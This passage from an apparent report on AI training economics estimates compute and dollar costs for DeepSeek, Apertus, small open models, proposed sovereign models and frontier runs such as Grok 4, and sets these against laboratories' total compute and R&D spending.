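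Published estimates differ for similar reasons. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 4 times a year and note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it could be 10. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, then estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given score has fallen. Its estimate is higher than the roughly threefold yearly improvement found in earlier work on language models, but broadly consistent with it.

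*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) studies the cost of running models rather than training them. It finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and from competition, which lowers profit margins. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining drop was a factor of about 3 each year.

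The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year. Its estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after one developer has reached it. The first model to reach a new level is often inefficient, because its developer cares more about getting there than about the cost. Later developers know that the level is possible, and they can distill from models that have already reached it. A rate based on the most efficient later models will also be higher than one based on typical models.

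GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $34 million at V3's training speed and GPU rental price. The table shows what matching GPT-4 would cost two years later if only the methods improved. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement.

| Yearly fall in compute | Compute after two years | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.8 million |
| 10 times | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $340,000 |
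| 16 times | 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP | $130,000 |
| 60 times | 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP | $9,000 |

The top row is close to what DeepSeek paid for a better model. The bottom row is closer to the price of distilling R1 into an existing model, so the higher rates could be right for some developers. Distillation moves much of the cost to whoever trained the teacher model. Developers who have to start from random parameters and collect their own data should budget with the lower rates, but those who can use other people's models and need to match only certain test scores may spend far less. Test scores also tend to overstate the ability of small models, which can be trained for particular kinds of question but have less room to store facts.

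### Who trains near-frontier open models in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. DeepSeek similarly estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its largest V4 model, released as a preview in April, was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. It had compared the model with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before V4 came out. These estimates also leave out any stronger systems that companies are using internally, because people outside the laboratories can't test them.

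DeepSeek stated V3's training cost in the opening pages of its report. The opening pages of the V4 report give the model sizes and the amounts of training text, but not the training cost.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP by the counting rule | Rent at V3's speed, $2–3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.3–8.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4–6 million |
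| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $16–24 million |

The V4 cost estimates are rough, because DeepSeek may have used different chips or reached a different speed. V4 was also harder to train than V3. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of V3 during its run, while V4's training error repeatedly spiked until DeepSeek found two ways to stabilize it. Fine-tuning adds an unknown amount, since DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into one. But even if the true cost were three times the estimate, V4-Pro's final run would have cost less than $75 million.

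V4-Pro's count is 3% below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The counting rule omits fine-tuning and other operations, so the full total may well exceed the threshold.

The other leading developers of open models include Moonshot, Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi in China, and Mistral in France. In DeepSeek's comparison, V4-Pro scored about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on public tests of how well models carry out tasks independently. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for it, which would cost $4.2 million to $6.3 million at late-2026 rents. V3's breakdown of hours and price by stage is still unusually detailed for a model from a commercial laboratory.

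These developers are all companies, and they may find it harder to pay for their next models than for their current ones. Users can run an open model on anyone's hardware, which keeps prices low. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of V4-Pro's output, about a ninth of the $30 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

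## Apertus and other models trained with public or academic money

Apertus is the best-documented attempt by public institutions to train a large model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. Its training used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, and renting the chips would have cost roughly $12 million to $18 million. Even so, it scored well below commercial models of the same size that anyone could download.

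### What Apertus took to train

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens and use all their parameters for every token, so the counting rule gives the larger one

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 operations, 7% more than the rule gives, probably mostly because the rule omits the comparisons between tokens. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, using 2,048 to 4,096 GH200s at a time. A GH200 combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, or 32% of its 16-bit peak, slightly slower than DeepSeek's chips.

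The 6 million hours leave out failures, loading times and the slow early stages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think repeating the run on a working system would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours.

| Basis of the price | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main run, rented at $2–3 an hour | 6.0 million | $12–18 million |
| Repeat run with interruptions, rented at $2–3 an hour | 8.8 million | $18–27 million |
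| Main run, value lost by owned chips plus electricity | 6.0 million | About $8 million |

The last row assumes that each chip was a year old and had cost $48,000, including its share of the server and network, which is the earlier estimate for an H100. No row includes the cost of the smaller model, the test runs, fine-tuning or salaries. The technical report lists a core team of 17 and dozens of other contributors.

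### Who paid, and why there was a supercomputer to use

CSCS granted the computing time as part of the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme. The run used Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 GH200s that also serves climate research, weather forecasting and other sciences. It used at most 4,096 of these chips at once, or 38%, and its 6 million hours were about 6% of what the whole machine could supply in a year. Buying 4,096 chips would have cost close to $200 million at the same $48,000 each, so the grant was worth far more to the universities than its rental price. Like BLOOM's developers, the universities could use a machine that their government had already decided to buy.

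Public supercomputers usually divide their time among many projects, which makes it hard to reserve thousands of chips for months. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains that CSCS had written software to divide Alps into separate clusters and move servers between them. This let CSCS lend Apertus more chips when a release deadline approached, although staff had to make each transfer by hand.

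Sharing CSCS's systems with other scientists caused some unusual problems. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, its requests looked like an attack meant to overwhelm other networks, and outside internet providers raised alarms. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, scientists in unrelated fields would have lost access to services they needed. Converting the training text into tokens also slowed the shared storage for everyone else.

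Alps needed months of work. In early runs, training speed varied widely because the storage could not deliver data steadily and a fault in Nvidia's driver kept interrupting the processors. The engineers moved the data to faster storage, turned off the faulty feature and patched an operating system bug that had been crashing servers. Hardware still failed every few hours, so the software saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which built Alps, co-wrote the paper by Coles and colleagues. A university that rented the same number of chips would have had to find or pay for much of this expertise.

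### How Apertus compares with commercial models

The table shows the fine-tuned models' scores, in percent, on tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran. The last column gives the average score on six tests that the team did not use to guide development.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Questions about Switzerland | Six held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
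| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 67.2 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B (Ai2) | 77.9 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 36.3 | 60.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 83.6 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 63.5 |

In the held-out tests, Apertus 70B scored about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that Meta had released 14 months earlier. Llama 3.3 70B beat it even on questions about Switzerland. Apertus did better than the commercial models on a test of common sense, and before fine-tuning it had the highest score on one multilingual test. The comparison covers only models that anyone can download, so Apertus was probably further behind the best closed models of September 2025.

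More compute alone might not have closed the gap, since OLMo 2 was also ahead on most tests with less than half as many parameters. The Swiss team had other aims besides high scores. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, and the full collection covers 1,811 languages. The team also removed text from sites that had opted out by January 2025, including text collected earlier, and changed the training method to keep the model from memorising passages. Unlike many rivals, it had not yet used reinforcement learning, which mostly improves mathematics and programming.

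Apertus is easier to copy than almost any commercial model because its team released the code, the scripts that rebuild its training text and saved copies from different stages of training. Anyone with $18 million to $27 million for chips could repeat the training run quite closely, whereas Meta had to assemble its own text when it copied GPT-3. But anyone who only wants a model that scores as well can download a better one for free, so the main reasons to repeat the run would be scientific or legal.

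### Ai2 and the cost of small open models

Ai2, the American nonprofit that developed OLMo 2, also publishes its data and code. One of its smaller models, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Its main training run took 61,440 H100-hours. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of that run at about $200,000. Ai2 gives no single price for Olmo 3, a later and larger model.

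Luo and colleagues, who are mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted to find out how little a laboratory could spend. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090 gaming cards. They claim that one version, which cost $4,370, matches Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024. Their best version cost $6,891 and came close to matching Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These prices depend on an unusually low charge for a chip-hour. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the renting out of gaming cards, so the RTX 5090 has no widely available public rental price. The team instead spread the cost of its own servers and their electricity over five years, which came to about 12,000 yuan a month for a server with eight cards:

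12,000 yuan ÷ (8 cards × 720 hours) ≈ 2.08 yuan ≈ $0.31 per chip-hour

14,262 chip-hours × $0.31 ≈ $4,400

This is the price for someone who owns the cards and keeps them busy for five years. The team uses market rental rates, including $3.25 an hour for an H100, for most of the models it compares with Puro-2B, so part of Puro-2B's advantage comes from the different accounting. The cheaper version took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $15,000 to $23,000 on H100s rented at $2 to $3 an hour and running at 40% utilization. That is three to five times the advertised price, but many research groups could still afford it.

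The table shows Luo and colleagues' estimates for several small models, with each model's average score on the same 15 tests.

| Model | Estimated cost of the final run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, cheaper version | $4,400 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, best version | $6,900 | 57.8 |
| YuLan-Mini 2.4B | $48,000 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | $84,000 | 55.1 |
| OLMoE | $200,000 | 48.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | $719,000 | 65.9 |
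| Llama 3.2 3B | $1.5 million | 52.2 |

The cheaper Puro-2B cost about a nineteenth of what Qwen2-1.5B is estimated to have cost. It needed about a sixth as many operations, and the rest of the difference comes from the lower price of each operation.

Some of the savings come from better methods. For the best version, the team kept the highest-rated text for late in training and averaged the last six saved copies of the model. The team estimates that reaching the same score without these steps would have cost $16,550, or 2.4 times as much. Using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications made training about 1.34 times as efficient, after allowing for a slight loss of quality.

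The quoted cost leaves out data preparation, experiments, failed runs and staff. For example, the team trained a small test model on each of many candidate sources to choose its data. It also relied on collections that others had cleaned, some of which contain artificial text. The team acknowledges that it did not check the whole collection for test questions, whose presence might have raised the scores.

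Even a cheap run needs a fairly expensive machine to finish quickly. The second phase used 96 cards, which the investment firm Yanfu helped provide. At the team's own price, twelve servers of the kind used cost about $1.3 million over five years. A laboratory with a single server, at a little over $100,000, could in principle train the cheaper version in about two and a half months. That would let it study how training works, but a model of this size matches only other small models, none of which were at the frontier when they were released.

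### A "usable" national model for Brazil or Mexico

A proposal for middle-income countries falls between these small models and Apertus. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model for $8 million to $14 million on H100s, or $20 million to $33 million on the older A100s.

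The estimate assumes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and a training time of either 90 or 150 days. The study suggests training for longer to save money, because a longer run needs fewer chips. It prices an H100 at $33,000, adds 30% for the rest of the hardware, and includes electricity. It leaves out staff, data, experiments and the building.

The study's main weakness is the chip speed it assumes. It multiplies the H100's 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second by a utilization of 55%, which gives 1.1 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. DeepSeek's chips reached about 3.4 × 10^14 when training V3, even though they also did most of their multiplications in 8-bit numbers. The chips that trained Apertus were slightly slower. The study also says that Brazil's 16% import duty adds millions of dollars, but its results are almost identical for the two countries. The table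 recalculates the hardware cost at DeepSeek's speed and adds the duty for Brazil.

| Length of run | Study's total, either country | Mexico at V3's speed | Brazil at V3's speed, with duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $13.9 million | $49 million | $56 million |
| 150 days | $8.4 million | $29 million | $34 million |

Malagon and colleagues set a limit of $52 million for such a project, based on one year of investment in a Mexican programme to extend internet access. Brazil's 90-day run would exceed that limit. It would also need about 1,130 chips and draw roughly a megawatt, the level at which the researchers expect permits and grid upgrades to cause delays. The slower run would fit within both limits.

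These are purchase prices, and the country would own the machine afterwards. Renting the same 2.45 million chip-hours at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $5 million to $7 million. A government that only wants a trained model should therefore rent, but one that wants a computer under its own control has to pay several times more than the study suggests. Either sum is small for a large state. Mexico's programme for internet access has received about $700 million a year, so the $49 million cluster would take 7% of one year's budget. Whether a large state funds a project of this size probably depends more on its priorities than on how much money it has.

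The study considers a model sufficient if it helps with education, legal reasoning, administration and local languages, and if the public can audit it. It explicitly excludes keeping pace with the frontier, although a footnote describes the same scale as "a credible frontier-level model". The plan borrows DeepSeek's amount of compute but not its recipe. "Usable" in this sense therefore does not match any of the three meanings of replication.

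The project would count as matching later if its model performed as well as V3, but buying the same amount of compute does not guarantee that. Apertus used twice as much compute as V3 and fell well short of commercial models with the same number of parameters. DeepSeek also had many more chips for experiments than the proposed cluster would contain. The study is more convincing as an estimate of the cost of gaining experience and control than of the cost of matching V3's performance.

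### Why most states cannot keep pace

In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that states have a growing reason to want their own models. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, including governments and businesses in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such models to become part of national cyber defence, so losing access without warning could be dangerous.

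Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless conclude that almost no state outside the United States and China can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Training costs are rising too quickly, and these two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Other states can realistically control where a model runs, what data it sees and how institutions use it. The paper recommends that these states negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models in reserve and build some capability with their neighbours. Woodward and Rogoyski published it as a draft, without peer review, because events were moving so fast.

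Alps gives a sense of the distance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues rank it among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. If every one of its GH200s trained a single model for a year at the speed achieved for Apertus, the total would be

10,752 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is five times what GPT-4 took, but less than a quarter of the estimate for xAI's Grok-3. Even if Switzerland stopped all other research on these chips for a year, it would still fall short of Grok-3, which was more than a year and a half old by late 2026. With more conviction, Switzerland could give a project like Apertus a larger share of the machine, but keeping pace would require much larger machines, replaced every few years.

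### Pooling machines across borders and over the internet

States could share the cost. Matching Grok-3's compute would take more than four machines like Alps running for a full year, and their chips would cost around $2.2 billion at $48,000 each. A small country is unlikely to spend that much on one model, but ten could contribute $220 million each. A trained model is also well suited to sharing because every partner can have a complete copy, whereas partners in a supercomputer have to divide its time. The partners would still have to agree on which languages and data to include, where to put the machine, and who could restrict its use. A country that relied on its partners' computer would be less exposed to US government decisions but would depend on its partners' decisions.

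Training is easier when all the chips are in one place, because the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For Apertus 70B, one complete set of corrections takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A training step on 4,096 chips took just under six seconds. The table compares that step time with the time needed to send one set of corrections between two sites.

| Connection between sites | Time to send 140 gigabytes |
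|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second, CSCS's entire outside connection | 3 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second, a fast home connection | 19 minutes |

Two national centres with connections like CSCS's could therefore split a run of this size without making it impractically slow, if they could reserve the whole line. Over ordinary internet connections, the sites would spend nearly all their time waiting if they exchanged corrections after every step. They could instead train separate copies of the model and average them once every several hundred steps. This would cut the traffic several hundredfold, but the copies would drift apart between averages, so the combined model may learn less from each token.

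Memory is a further obstacle for volunteers. Apertus 70B needed at least 32 GH200s, which would cost about $1.5 million, to hold everything required for training. Leela Zero's volunteers could each contribute with one graphics card, but anyone training a full copy of a model this size would need a small cluster. About 87 universities with 32 such chips each could supply Apertus's 6 million chip-hours in three months, if averaging the copies lost nothing and every cluster ran without interruption. The universities would need no new supercomputer, but they would have to give up their own work on those chips for those three months.

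## The frontier of 2025 and 2026: estimating costs that are not disclosed

Outsiders can estimate what DeepSeek-V4 cost to train because DeepSeek published the model's size and the amount of training text. The leading American laboratories rarely publish either number. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run probably cost about half a billion dollars, roughly a hundred times Li's figure for GPT-3. That is about 1% of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The cost of a final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

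### Grok 4: about half a billion dollars

Epoch AI starts from what xAI said about training Grok-3 and how much it had scaled up training for Grok 4. From this it estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is 102 days on 100,000 chips. It assumes a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour:

246 million × $2 ≈ $490 million

A second method adds the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the rest of the hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips seldom draw their full power:

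2.46 × 10^8 hours × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 kilowatt-hours

At 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million. With the lost value of the chips, the total again comes to $490 million.

The exact match is partly luck. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives about $315 million of lost value if each chip cost $48,000, including its share of the server and network, and was a year old when training began. Electricity would bring the total to roughly $350 million.

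The chip-hour estimate is a bigger problem. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. BLOOM, OPT-175B, DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus all ran at 32% to 48%. xAI also used an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning, which tends to lower utilization. Unless xAI made heavy use of 8-bit numbers, the run probably took fewer operations or more hours than Epoch AI estimates. At 40% utilization, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 347 million chip-hours and cost about $690 million.

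Epoch AI acknowledges that xAI's statements are often vague and that both estimates are very uncertain. A range of $350 million to $700 million seems reasonable for the final run. Buying 100,000 H100s with servers and networking would have cost about $4.8 billion.

### Putting limits on a closed model

No comparable estimate seems to exist for the closed models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known run. The estimates for other closed models of 2025 were already weak. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative, because it depends on a guess about how much larger Opus was than Anthropic's mid-sized models. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, because the main evidence was Anthropic's remark that the model had cost a few tens of millions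 of dollars.

An outsider can still work out a ceiling from the hardware. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest sites planned for 2026, was due to have 400,000 GB200 chips, with about the computing power of a million H100s. If the whole site trained one model for four months at 40% utilization, the run would take

10^6 × 120 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

or eight times Grok 4's estimated compute. That is 2.9 billion H100-hours, which would cost $5.8 billion to $8.6 billion at $2 to $3 an hour. A developer could also combine several sites, but using all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would only raise the ceiling to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

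Open-weight models with similar scores provide a floor for a closed model's training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, and renting the hardware would cost an estimated $16 million to $24 million. By DeepSeek's account, the model was three to six months behind the frontier. A closed model with similar scores could therefore have taken as little as 10^25 FLOP if its developer was equally efficient. This floor is uncertain because a laboratory with better methods might need less compute, and an open model trained on a rival's answers needs less than the rival did. Closed models stronger than V4-Pro have to be compared with a stronger open model.

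These limits differ by a factor of about 400 in compute and more than 500 in cost, from $16 million to $8.6 billion. They rule out a final run costing tens of billions of dollars, but they are too far apart to show whether one laboratory spent more than another.

### Why the final run has become a poor measure

GPT-3's final run consisted of pretraining, a single long computation on a large amount of text that people had already written. A reasoning model also needs a large reinforcement learning stage, which costs more per operation because the model writes its attempts one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the article and 1% to 10% in its appendix.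 At 25% utilization for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, the same number of operations costs two and a half times as much in reinforcement learning.

Developers also use models to generate training data for other models, as in distillation, which makes it hard to say where a run begins. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data.

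Experiments probably matter most. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's 2024 spending, which Epoch AI reconstructed from documents OpenAI showed investors that September. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on serving customers and $1 billion on "research compute" amortized over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Adding the training compute brought its estimate for research and development (R&D) compute to $5 billion.

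It then estimated the final run of each important model that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona and an outside estimate of the cluster's size.

| GPT-4.5's final run | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

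The geometric mean of each range gives 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, or about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to chip-hours. The final runs came to about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

That share changes little with the accounting assumption. If OpenAI had spread its research compute over four years, R&D compute would have been $7 billion and the share 7%. If the reported $1 billion was the whole amount, the share would have been 12%. The documents are a bigger source of uncertainty because they included projections for the last quarter, though Epoch AI found them plausible given OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large losses.

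Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
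| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

All three ratios in the last column are above Cottier and colleagues' older range of 1.2 to 4, but the two measures differ. Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute used to develop one model, while a company's R&D budget also pays for basic research, models it never releases and early work on the next generation. The shares also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

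Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D budgets on final runs, since they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. This holds for MiniMax but not for Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models the share is 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D budget still includes the work on them.

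### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about a hundred times more compute with each full generation of GPT models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as programming. Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

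Until about September 2024, most language models took about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, known as post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods allow a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to match one that would otherwise have cost $202 million. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies with the test used.

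OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, or trained the smaller model further until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, enough problems to train on, and the spare chips for experiments. Each trial takes longer on a larger model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI was under pressure to move quickly.

GPT-5 was no cheaper to develop, even though its final training run cost less. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and the company probably spent much of the increase working out how to use the new methods.

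Savings of this kind are temporary. According to one estimate, developers could increase compute for the later stage tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts with 1% of pretraining's compute would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its compute to check this prediction against.

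Company budgets can lower the upper bound on what a run costs in 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year. If half goes to R&D, as in 2025, and final training runs take a tenth of the R&D share, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend $2.5 billion on the final runs of all the models it releases. A single run is unlikely to cost more than that unless OpenAI has changed how it divides its compute. The lower bound stays the same, because a flagship model can take less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did.

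### What keeping pace costs

A company's total compute spending is now easier to estimate than the cost of any one model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. That quarter's spending would have paid for about 20 training runs like Grok 4's. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both faster than the cost of final training runs, which has grown 2.4-fold a year.

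Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading laboratory had in December 2025 from owned and rented chips. It expresses this as the number of H100s with the same computing power. The last column shows how long each laboratory would have needed to complete the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4 if it had used all its computing power.

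| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Days for Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 10 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 17 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed its power use, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

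Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that price, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, though OpenAI owned very little of it. A newcomer would need comparable capacity to compete in both research and products, but it could start with less.

### Training compute and serving compute

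These budgets also pay for answering users' questions. Anthropic's share-offering documents give the clearest view of the split between that and R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines disclosed figures with its own estimates for free users and research.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
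| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

So about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026 went on developing models or on staff using Claude at work. The filing does not separate those two uses, and the second is probably growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, is doubling roughly every month. A researcher who uses a model to write code for the next one is using the same kind of computation as a customer would, but it counts as R&D.

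The split can shift quickly. OpenAI used nearly three-quarters of its compute for R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's first-half figures predate a surge in demand that led it to buy extra capacity. Applying the two-thirds share to the third quarter would put R&D and internal use at roughly $6.5 billion, but the true figure could be much lower if most of the extra capacity served customers.

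Customers now pay for much of this research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about $10.8 billion, or 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, after serving costs, marketing and the fees of companies that resell Claude. That more than covered its $5.9 billion of R&D compute, though it also had to pay salaries and other costs from what was left. A year earlier, it had kept only about $23 million, or 2 cents of each dollar, against at least $1.2 billion of R&D compute. Anthropic had to rely on investors' money then, and a new laboratory would have to do the same with much larger bills.

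### Who pays for the data centers

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, build much of the capacity that laboratories rent. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and a forecast $777 billion in 2026. Other estimates for 2026 are lower, partly because analysts kept raising their forecasts. The lowest, from FactSet (2026), is a little over $690 billion. This spending also covers ordinary cloud servers, buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute used for AI probably does not go to the leading laboratories either.

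Until recently these companies could pay from the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash that comes in before any investment. From mid-2023 to early 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow grew 23%. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their combined spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter, though the date varied widely by company. Oracle's spending already exceeded its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's was not projected to do so until 2028. Amazon was close. The Next Web (2026) reports that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

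All five companies were still profitable, because accounting spreads the cost of a data center over its working life, even though the builder pays upfront. They can therefore borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon sold bonds. In China, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, secured a $30 billion loan, The Information reported in September 2026.

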